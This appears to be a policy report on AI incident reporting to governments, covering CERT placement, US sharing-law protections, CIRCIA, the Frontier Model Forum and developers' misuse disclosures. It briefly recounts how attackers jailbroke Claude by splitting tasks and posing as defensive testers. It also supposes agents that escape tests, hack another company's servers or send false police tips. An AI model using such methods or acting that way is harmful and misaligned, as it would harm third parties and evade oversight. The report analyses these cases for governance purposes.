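Relationships also depend on what people expect to happen to a report, and therefore on which organisation the CERT belongs to. Japan's main coordination team is an independent non-profit, and the company that runs Austria's internet domains also runs its national team. Finland's team is part of the communications regulator. Britain, Canada and Australia have put theirs inside signals intelligence agencies.

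Robert Morgus, Isabel Skierka, Mirko Hohmann and Tim Maurer compared national teams for the think tanks New America and the Global Public Policy Institute in *National CSIRTs and Their Role in Computer Security Incident Response* (2015). They recommended keeping the teams organisationally separate from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. An intelligence agency may want to keep a software flaw secret in order to use it, while a CERT exists to get flaws fixed. Companies and foreign CERTs that suspect this conflict may stop sending reports, even if the agency behaves well. The argument is plausible, but the study was qualitative and could not measure how many reports a team lost because of its organisational placement.

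Britain did the opposite a year later. Its national CERT had opened in the Cabinet Office in 2014, and in October 2016 the government merged it into a new National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) within GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Robert Hannigan, who led GCHQ when the government planned the centre, defended the choice in a 2019 paper for the Royal United Services Institute. He argued that GCHQ had technical experts and secret information about attackers that a new civilian body would have struggled to obtain. To limit the conflict over security flaws, GCHQ published its process for deciding which ones to disclose. The NCSC has a leading role in that process, but outsiders cannot check individual decisions.

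Companies did report to the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre, which recorded 1,131 reported incidents in its first year. But nobody knows how many it would have received in the Cabinet Office, and the count also rises when attacks do. Placing the centre in GCHQ also did not ensure that victims knew whom to call. The National Audit Office, which had no part in the response to the WannaCry worm, found that when it hit the National Health Service in May 2017, local organisations reported it to various bodies, including the police, because the health service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack. Some staff shared information over WhatsApp when email was down. These findings suggest that a tested contact list can matter more in the first hours than the CERT's parent organisation.

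A regulator knows its industry and can require companies to report, and a company may need to send only one notice to meet its legal duties. But the company is then reporting its failure to an organisation that may be able to fine it. Britain's NCSC presents its separation from the data protection regulator as an advantage. Under a 2023 agreement between the two, the NCSC does not share a company's information with the regulator without the company's consent.

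An independent CERT has neither of these conflicts, and foreign companies may find it easier to trust. But it has no powers, gets little classified information and still needs funding. Even a formally independent body can be unable to keep its data from the government. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses the original CERT, depends heavily on Pentagon money. In 2016 a US judge confirmed that the institute's Pentagon-funded research on the anonymity network Tor had identified a criminal suspect, and that investigators had obtained the information by subpoena.

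The best agency to receive reports from AI developers may depend on the type of report. For stolen model weights, an intelligence agency's knowledge of foreign hackers could outweigh the drawbacks of its reputation for secrecy. For a capability discovery, the same agency might be tempted to use what the developer found, and a developer with customers abroad would have to explain why it told a spy agency first. A civilian team could receive both kinds of report and bring in intelligence staff under published rules. This would add a step to the response, sometimes in the middle of the night, so the team would need someone on duty with the authority to decide when to involve them.

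## Legal protection for reports, and what happened when it lapsed

Under the 2015 sharing law, a company gets its strongest protection from lawsuits only if it reports to the right agency. Congress wrote the law with computer intrusions in mind, so it covers some AI incidents well and others hardly at all. The law has expired twice since September 2025.

### What the 2015 sharing law protects

The law applies only to threat indicators and defensive measures. A threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify an attack or a weakness, such as a malicious address, a way past a security control, a flaw in software, or the harm an intrusion caused. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of an engineering company that describes the types of files an intruder took, to warn others with similar files. A defensive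 measure detects, prevents or limits a threat to a computer system, but the term excludes tools that damage or break into someone else's system.

The company must be sharing for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove any personal details that it knows are not directly related to the threat. It also has to select what it sends, because DHS and DOJ warn that the law may not cover the full contents of a hacked computer or network logs in bulk, although it would cover indicators extracted from them. This is awkward for a developer that suspects someone has copied its weights, because the quickest response would be to send all its logs to the government's analysts.

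The liability shield, set out in the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), requires courts to dismiss any case against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators in accordance with the law. A developer that followed the rules could have a case dismissed if a customer sued it for passing on their account details. But the shield covers only the sharing, so a customer whose data an intruder took could still sue over the poor security that let the intruder in.

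A similar legal protection covers companies that monitor their own systems for attacks. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that industry values the protection because such monitoring might otherwise violate wiretapping rules.

The antitrust exemption lets companies exchange indicators and help one another respond to a threat without breaking competition law, as long as they don't use this as cover for conduct such as price fixing. It may matter less than it seems, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Five AI developers could share information about an intruder under the exemption, but it probably wouldn't cover an agreement to delay their next models because of a dangerous capability.

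The U.S. Code requires agencies to withhold shared indicators when they are requested under federal or state public-records laws. Sharing them does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection, so a developer can describe what a thief took and still claim it as a trade secret in court.

No government body may use a shared indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through an enforcement action, although regulators may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. The word "lawful" leaves some doubt about whether this protects a company that broke a rule, and a regulator could presumably still open a case with evidence it found elsewhere. Prosecutors have more freedom and may use indicators in cases of computer fraud, espionage and trade secret theft. This helps a developer that wants a thief convicted, but it might worry one whose own agent broke into another company's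 servers, although computer fraud generally requires intent.

### Reports to agencies other than Homeland Security

The shield covers indicators that a company shares with an ISAC or another company. For a report to the government to be shielded, the company has to send its indicators to CISA, which runs the Homeland Security process, through AIS, a web form, email or one of CISA's sharing programmes. A first report that goes straight to the FBI, the NSA or CAISI is not shielded, even if that agency immediately forwards it to Homeland Security, according to DHS and DOJ. The company does keep the other protections, including those on public records, privilege and regulators' use.

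There are two exceptions. A company may discuss a threat with its own federal regulator, and it may talk to any federal agency about an indicator it has already shared, to describe the threat or work out a defence. Frontier developers have no dedicated federal regulator, so the second exception is more useful to them. A developer could email CISA a short description of the suspected theft and then phone the NSA about it. The email has to come first, and staff on duty need to know that, including at night.

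The company's lawyers also wanted to know whether a report to one agency can reach another. The real-time process is designed to send indicators automatically to the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The heads of all these bodies must agree on any control that would delay or change an indicator on the way. Sharing this widely is sensible for malicious addresses, but an account of how to make a model do something dangerous should have far fewer readers.

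The president can give a second agency the same status as Homeland Security after 30 days' notice to Congress, but the law excludes the Pentagon, including the NSA. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, would be eligible. Emil Michael, who is designing the task force's reporting system, works at the Pentagon. If developers had to send their first reports there, those reports would not have the legal protection unless Congress changed the law.

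### Which AI reports the law covers

The table applies the definitions to different kinds of AI report. Its entries are interpretations of the law's text, and a court could disagree with them.

| What the developer reports | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied model weights | Covered | Describes how the intruder got in and what they took |
| A competitor distilled a model through ordinary accounts | Doubtful | Breaking consumer terms of service is not enough to count as a threat |
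| A criminal used a model to attack networks | Covered | Describes attack methods and addresses |
| A state used a model to write propaganda | Not covered | Nobody attacked a computer system |
| An agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers | Covered | The definition does not require a human attacker |
| An agent sent a false tip to the police | Not covered | The tip did not threaten a computer system |
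| A model found a flaw in widely used software | Covered | A flaw counts even if nobody has exploited it |
| A model became unusually good at hacking | Doubtful | General skill is neither a flaw nor a specific method |
| A model can help someone design a pathogen | Not covered | The danger is not to computer systems |

It is doubtful that the law covers distillation, because distillation can look like ordinary paid use. The case for coverage would be stronger if the competitor had used stolen passwords or bypassed a technical control. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that there was a good argument that the existing definitions cover a lot of what AI needs, but that Congress should "absolutely" add distillation.

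The hardest case is a capability discovery with no attacker. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a web server has a good claim to protection, because the law counts a flaw as a security vulnerability even before anyone misuses it. The claim is weaker if the developer reports only that its model can break into well-defended networks, since that describes no particular flaw or method. The law therefore protects a working exploit more clearly than a general warning, even though the exploit is dangerous to circulate. It doesn't protect a report about the pathogen at all, because both the definitions and the required purpose concern information systems.

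A developer can still legally send a report that the law doesn't cover, and other laws may protect that report. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, for example, keeps some voluntary submissions out of public-records releases and civil lawsuits. But that act is for information about critical infrastructure, and AI isn't designated as critical infrastructure. For a pathogen finding, the developer would probably have to rely on a confidentiality agreement with the agency and the ordinary public-records exemption for confidential business information, neither of which bars a lawsuit.

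### Two lapses and little data

The law first expired at the end of 30 September 2025, as a government shutdown began. It returned about six weeks later, on 12 November, when President Trump signed the bill that ended the shutdown. It lapsed again when the next extension ran out on 30 January 2026, and returned about four days later, on 3 February. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) also counts two lapses. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) refers to "a handful", but the extension dates allow for only two. Information that companies had shared before each lapse stayed protected.

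If the legal protection matters as much as companies say, sharing should have fallen during these lapses, but nobody appears to have published a count of reports before, during and after them. The audited AIS figures end in 2024, and the inspectors general report every two years, so their figures for the lapses may not appear until late 2027.

The most direct evidence is Daniel's impression. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He supports renewing the law, so he had little reason to play down the damage. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. He also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, but attributed this to cuts in staff and funding.

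Industry groups have mostly made predictions. Thirty-five of them warned that sharing could suffer without new protections (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Their warning may be right, but it is not evidence that sharing fell in October 2025.

The lapses were also a poor test of how much the legal protections affected reporting. The longer one coincided with a government shutdown that sent many of CISA's staff home, so reports might have dropped only because fewer people were there to receive them. Companies had good reason to expect Congress to restore the law, and many had sharing agreements and habits that would continue through a few weeks of legal uncertainty. Some protections also came from other sources, including the 2014 antitrust statement.

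Companies still had fears about sharing information while the law was in force. Wiley Rein's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* (2024) summarises an inspectors' report which found that legal and competitive concerns still limited private sharing, as did fear of regulatory consequences after cooperating with law enforcement. The legal protection may have only a modest effect, or companies may doubt that it would hold up in court. The available evidence can't show which explanation is right.

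At most, the lapses suggest that established members don't leave within six weeks of losing legal protection. An AI channel would need companies to start sharing, and some of what they shared would be more damaging than an internet address. Daniel's tentative remark about newcomers is therefore more relevant to AI than his observation that existing sharing hardly changed.

### The fight over renewal

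Congress has extended the law for short periods through spending bills. The latest extension, approved on 2 September 2026, runs to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 8 December the House released a bipartisan bill that would fund the government to 19 March 2027 and extend the law again, Matishak reported. Unless Congress passes that bill or another extension by 11 December, the law will lapse for a third time.

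Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if it included his amendment to stop the government from trying to restrict speech, for example by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. He objects to attempts by the agency CISA during the Biden administration to influence how platforms moderated posts, including those about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law, which has the same initials.

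This law seems to have little to do with government pressure on platforms, though that pressure is a reasonable worry. Its definition of a threat excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, and a post about an election is not an attack on a computer system. Paul's objection would be stronger against a version of the law rewritten for AI. If Congress extended the law to reports of influence campaigns, companies and agencies would exchange information about what people had written, and some of those writings might be lawful speech by Americans.

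Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that they hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Trump administration has also repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. The argument for one is that a company's lawyers may have to approve a sharing agreement that will run for years, and they can't count on a protection that might disappear in a few months.

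Peters has introduced two bills that would extend the law through fiscal year 2035. One would also have protected companies retroactively for what they shared during the 2025 lapse. A House committee unanimously approved its own renewal bill in 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026. Renewal may become more likely when Democrats take over the Senate, because Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to lead the relevant committee there, co-sponsored Peters' original bill. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give Congress time to add AI to the definitions.

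### Limited immunity in aviation

American aviation has a narrower arrangement that has lasted much longer. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington because the crew misunderstood an instruction. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began to receive the reports instead.

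NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and it returns a slip to the pilot as proof of filing. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can avoid the fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years. The violation still goes on record. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA forwards reports of those with the names attached.

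An AI version could take near-miss reports from individual engineers and give them to a body that has no power over their employers. But reports would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are only a few frontier developers, while NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. The immunity in NASA's system also protects a person's licence but doesn't prevent lawsuits, which worry an AI company more. And a system with a ten-day filing period is designed to collect lessons, so it would not help a developer whose model weights are being copied off a server.

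### Compulsory reports under CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) both requires reports and protects them. Covered companies will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. If a company does not report, CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena. CISA may pass what it obtains by subpoena to prosecutors or regulators, so a company that does not report can lose protections it would have kept by reporting on time.

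The duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. It proposed a rule in April 2024 and was supposed to finish it by October 2025, but that year the agency moved its target to May 2026. It is unclear whether CISA has since published the final rule.

Like the 2015 sharing law, CIRCIA protects proprietary information, keeps reports out of public-records releases, limits regulators' use of them and shields companies from liability for submitting them. Wiley Rein notes that it also requires much more information, including a description of the affected systems, the categories of information taken and the effect on operations. The firm is concerned about the burden, as would be expected given that it advises companies that would have to comply. It also asks whether agencies can make meaningful use of the reports. In Laube and Böhme's model, the value of a reporting duty depended on whether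 they could.

CIRCIA limits the use of reports as evidence more than the 2015 law does. Nobody may use the report in court or obtain it through discovery, the process by which the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from each other. The same applies to drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare the report. This protection doesn't cover server logs or engineers' emails from before the report.

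The law may not cover every frontier developer. A large one might count as part of the information technology sector, depending on how the final rule defines a covered company. The law would not cover a capability discovery in any case, because no cyber incident has occurred.

### The task force's meeting of 12 November

The Super Intelligence Force discussed legal risk at a White House meeting on 12 November 2026, but news reports differ on what it did. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an anonymous administration official, who said the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. According to the official, the task force told the agencies that their older standards for acting against companies after cyber incidents might be discouraging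 useful reports.

Reuters relied on a more cautious statement from an administration spokesperson, who said members discussed options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. That protection would go to the victim of an attack, such as a bank, rather than to the developer whose model carried it out. Both accounts could be true if the meeting covered both groups. But the claim that the task force advised agencies to protect AI companies rests on one anonymous official, and neither account describes a policy that any agency has adopted.

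The advice would also give developers limited reassurance. An agency's promise not to act doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, and the agency can withdraw it. The 12-month limit is also a problem, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. A company that reports in January 2027 needs to know that the agency still won't act in 2029, so the promise would have to apply permanently to reports made during the 12 months.

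Developers also have reason to doubt that the policy will last. A month before the meeting, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Days after Trump and leading developers signed a nonbinding safety accord, the Federal Trade Commission had raised the threat of legal action over unsafe AI products.

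### What protection costs victims and courts

These protections can disadvantage people harmed by an incident. Suppose an AI agent damages a small company's records and the developer reports this to the government in confidence. That report might be the victim's best evidence. If the victim can't get it through a public-records request or a court, they may have to work out what happened without it, and may never learn that an AI agent was responsible. Courts would also have fewer chances to decide what care developers owe to others, and a developer that expects no lawsuit has less reason to be careful. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record, which a confidential report does not provide.

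The usual reply is that the law can protect the report without protecting the underlying conduct, as CIRCIA does. The victim can't obtain the report but can still demand the logs, question the engineers and sue over the failure itself. In principle, the victim is no worse off than if the developer had told the government nothing, and the government may be able to prevent the next incident.

This argument is mostly convincing, but it holds only if the victim knows there is something to sue over and the logs still exist. A developer could also have its lawyers run the whole investigation as preparation for the report, then argue that everything the investigation produced is protected. Two conditions would address much of this without requiring the government to release the report. The developer would have to preserve its original records from the moment it suspects an incident, and notify identifiable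 victims, after a delay if investigators need one.

A narrow shield also does less to encourage reporting, because it protects only the document, and much of a developer's legal risk comes from other people learning that the incident happened. In the worked example with government warnings, legal risk raised the cost of a report from 2 to 4, and the group had to catch at least 25% of concealed incidents for reporting to be worthwhile. If a shield removed half of the added cost, a report would cost 3 and future membership would be worth 0.8 × (8 − 3) / 0.2 = 20, so the minimum would fall to 3/20, or 15%. Complete immunity would lower it to about 8%, but the victims would then bear the loss. For serious incidents, the narrow shield is probably the better choice, with penalties for silence partly offsetting the weaker encouragement to report. Aviation's more generous terms suit near-misses better,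 because by definition nobody has suffered a harm to sue over.

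## What developers share about misuse and model theft

AI developers regularly publish reports about people who misuse their models, but they publish very little about thefts from their own systems. They also exchange information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, which governments cannot join.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all of its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). According to the Forum's May 2026 brief, those firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include xAI, which developed Grok, or any Chinese company.

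The voluntary agreement covers three categories of information. "Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws" include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. "Threats" are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, so a firm could share an intruder's methods or internet addresses. "Capabilities of concern" are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

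These categories fit attacks on models better than misuse of them. A new jailbreak that a criminal used to write malware would clearly qualify. A propaganda campaign that needed no jailbreak probably wouldn't, because the agreement concerns serious risks to national security and public safety. The published examples don't include a completed theft of weights, although the method the thief used to get in would count as a threat.

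The Forum has published only an outline of how firms share an item. The item must fit one of the categories, and the Forum's confidential system then sends it to the teams at other firms that work on that problem. Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler version with material that was already public, alerting researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published threat reports.

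The Frontier Model Forum says recipients may use shared information for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including threat detection, model evaluations and incident planning. This limit is a sensible response to the fear that a shared discovery will help a rival catch up, but it would be hard to enforce. A researcher who learns how another company's model acquired a skill can't forget it when working on the next model, and outsiders wouldn't be able to tell whether the researcher had used that knowledge.

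In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The Forum said the exchange had improved members' security.

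The Forum did not publish the number of items shared, an example of a specific improvement, how long an item took to reach other firms, or how many members had contributed. One company could be supplying nearly everything, as happened with CISA's AIS service. Three months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had written in *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of how the agreement was used were unclear. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category without exposing secrets, although with six members it might have to avoid naming the contributors.

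As far as is publicly known, governments do not receive these items through the Forum. The original agreement restricted sharing to members. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier companies first and to build channels with governments "as needed". A member can brief an agency on its own findings, but it would presumably need another firm's permission to pass on what that firm had shared.

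### The planned AI-ISAC

The US government has been planning its own channel since July 2025, when President Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The center would share information about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure industries. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the Department of Homeland Security was to create and run it, with help from the Commerce Department's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

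Six months later the plan was still a draft memo. Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters on 3 February 2026 that officials were considering several options and had no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that he wanted a balance between government and industry leadership. He also hoped to avoid a government body that ran parallel to companies' own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

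Other projects have since taken over parts of this work. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the White House set up a group in July 2026 in which AI developers and essential services share information about software flaws found by AI. In August, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, praised a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for handling such flaws at scale, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Neither project is an obvious place to report a stolen model.

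Trump then assigned the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, Geller reported in October (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). The public plans did not include CISA. They still didn't a month later, when experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Nobody appears to have announced that the AI-ISAC has opened or that the government has dropped it, so its last known stage is the February memo.

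Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson in August that choosing a lead agency for AI security would make agencies fight over control. CISA does seem to be losing influence, since Trump's June order told the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and the national cyber director to set up the flaw-sharing group.

The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC built around a technology rather than an industry. The Space ISAC is a typical industry ISAC. Visner (2026) testified to Congress that it is led and funded mainly by its industry and academic members, has written agreements with several US agencies, and runs a watch center that has monitored threats to space systems since 2023. Its members run similar equipment, so an attack on one satellite operator is likely to interest the others.

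The members of an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) would have less in common than the members of a center that serves one industry. A developer wants to know how an intruder reached a rival's model weights, while a hospital wants to know whether AI-written emails are fooling its staff. It is also unclear who would pay for the center and who would set its rules. If developers ran it, banks and hospitals might get only what developers chose to release, and developers would have little reason to describe their own failures to hundreds of customers.

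IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that a new center is unnecessary. It treats AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and notes that there is no ISAC for phishing or for customised malware. Existing ISACs already discuss AI threats, know their members' systems and have ways to exchange sensitive information with the government. IT-ISAC has an interest in this argument because it would lose some of its role to a new center, but it is right about attacks on ordinary companies. A bank needs to know how to stop a fraudulent payment, whether or not a model wrote the message. The argument is much weaker for reports of stolen weights or a dangerous capability, because few members of existing ISACs would have the expertise to assess such reports or any way to act on them.

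### Published misuse reports

Developers' threat reports are the largest public record of misuse. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its reports typically describe who the operators appeared to be, what they asked the model to do and how much attention their work attracted.

Some of this information reached other companies directly. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2025, describes accounts that OpenAI linked to possible North Korean hackers. While asking ChatGPT for help with their code, the users revealed where they stored malicious programs that security companies had not yet seen. OpenAI submitted the programs to an online scanning service, and several vendors began to detect them. OpenAI also exchanged information with Meta about a romance and investment scam that appeared to come from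 Cambodia. OpenAI could see the scammers translating messages, and Meta could see the accounts that sent them.

Anthropic gave an unusually clear timeline for one case. In mid-September 2025 it detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November.

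Anthropic's report explained how the attackers got past Claude's safeguards. They split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. But several security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no threat indicators, so other defenders could not search their own networks for the same group. Anthropic may have given these to the authorities. It said it had shared technical indicators with authorities in an earlier case, reported in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations.

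OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 described Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research center in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranians' AI-written social media comments drew little attention, but some of the Russian claims spread so far that officials denied them. A private warning would have helped those officials most if it had come before they had to respond.

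Most threat reports don't include when the developer first noticed the activity or when it told a government, so outsiders can't calculate the delay between the two. Developers also often write that they share information "where appropriate", which could mean a detailed file to the FBI or a short email to another company. The reports would be far more useful for judging a channel if each case included the dates of the first known misuse, its detection and the first notice to an authority. By the time of publication, these dates would rarely help an attacker.

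### Passing on user data

The most useful information in a misuse report often raises the greatest privacy concerns. Investigators want the account holder's name, payment details and conversations. Those conversations may also cover the person's health, marriage or legal problems, and someone who asks about malware may be a student or a novelist.

The US Stored Communications Act generally stops companies that provide communication services to the public from voluntarily giving users' messages or records to the government without legal process. It has exceptions, including for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. Whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot is not settled, so a cautious lawyer might assume it does. The 2015 sharing law overrides such limits for threat indicators, but it doesn't cover information about most influence campaigns or plans for physical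 violence.

A shooting in Canada showed the risk of setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user whose conversations involved violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided it had seen no credible or imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. OpenAI said that reporting too readily can harm young people and their families and invade users' privacy. It has since loosened its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would now report such an account.

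That case makes the earlier decision look wrong, but nobody has published how many of the similar accounts OpenAI reviewed belonged to people who never hurt anyone. With more than a billion weekly users, even a very accurate filter would flag many harmless people. In an invented example, if 10,000 users were planning violence and a filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of the other billion, it would flag about 9,000 dangerous users and 100,000 harmless ones. Staff therefore have to review cases before anyone calls the police.

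For less urgent cases, a developer could report in two steps. It would first describe the method and the suspected crime without identifying the user, and preserve the records. Investigators who wanted the name and the conversations would then ask a court for them. The court request adds days, which matters less for a propaganda network than for an attack on a hospital. Reporting in two steps also helps with a constitutional problem. If an agency asks a developer to search particular users' conversations, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and apply the limits on police searches. Officials should therefore be able to use a channel to describe attack methods to developers, but not to request searches of named people.

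### Stolen weights and stolen secrets

No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder copied a frontier model's weights. The known leaks happened in other ways. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online soon after Meta released it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a version of one of its older models. Both leaks became known because the files were public. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep them hidden, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no thefts have happened.

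The evidence about stolen secrets is better. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been taken.

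OpenAI's reasoning may have been correct, but a company cannot easily rule out foreign involvement by itself. The FBI might have recognised the hacker's methods from another case. A vague reporting trigger would also miss this sort of incident, since the hacker took neither model weights nor customer data. The public learned about it from journalists more than a year later.

Google acted differently when it discovered a theft by one of its engineers, Linwei Ding. Ding began uploading confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022. Google found the uploads more than a year and a half later, in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It referred the case to the FBI within days, and agents searched his home in early January 2024. A jury convicted him of economic espionage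 and trade secret theft in January 2026. Google had a named suspect, clear evidence and a good prospect of conviction, which probably made the decision to report much easier than for a company that knew only that someone had been inside its network.

### Distillation

Developers have been much more open about distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the accusation in a February 2026 memo to a House committee. That same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

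The US government made its own accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named the same three companies plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also said that DeepSeek had targeted reasoning and other specialised abilities to train its V3 and R1 models, and that Alibaba had used distillation to improve its Qwen models.

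The advisory describes how the companies avoided detection. They sent requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the user is, and proxies known as "transfer stations", and they shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. If a US company blocked one route, their software switched to another. They also checked whether the US company was deliberately degrading its answers. Because the companies spread their requests across providers, no single developer could see a whole campaign. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies listed the US models each firm had targeted. Some of that detail probably came from the developers, which hold the logs, but intelligence agencies may have learned some of it in China.

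The advisory appeared more than six months after Anthropic's public accusations and about 20 months after OpenAI's first one. The agencies may have warned developers privately in the meantime. If they didn't, they responded slowly to companies that could change their routes automatically.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The US agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in general, but object to the scale, the disguised access and the breach of the developers' terms of use. Using false accounts to get around a ban is hard to defend as ordinary research, though violating a company's terms is much less serious than breaking into its servers.

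People disagree more about how much the Chinese companies gained. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Developers can use logs to count the answers a company collected, but not to measure how much worse its model would have been without them. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax, so the combined total is little help in judging any one company.

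### How candid each kind of report is likely to be

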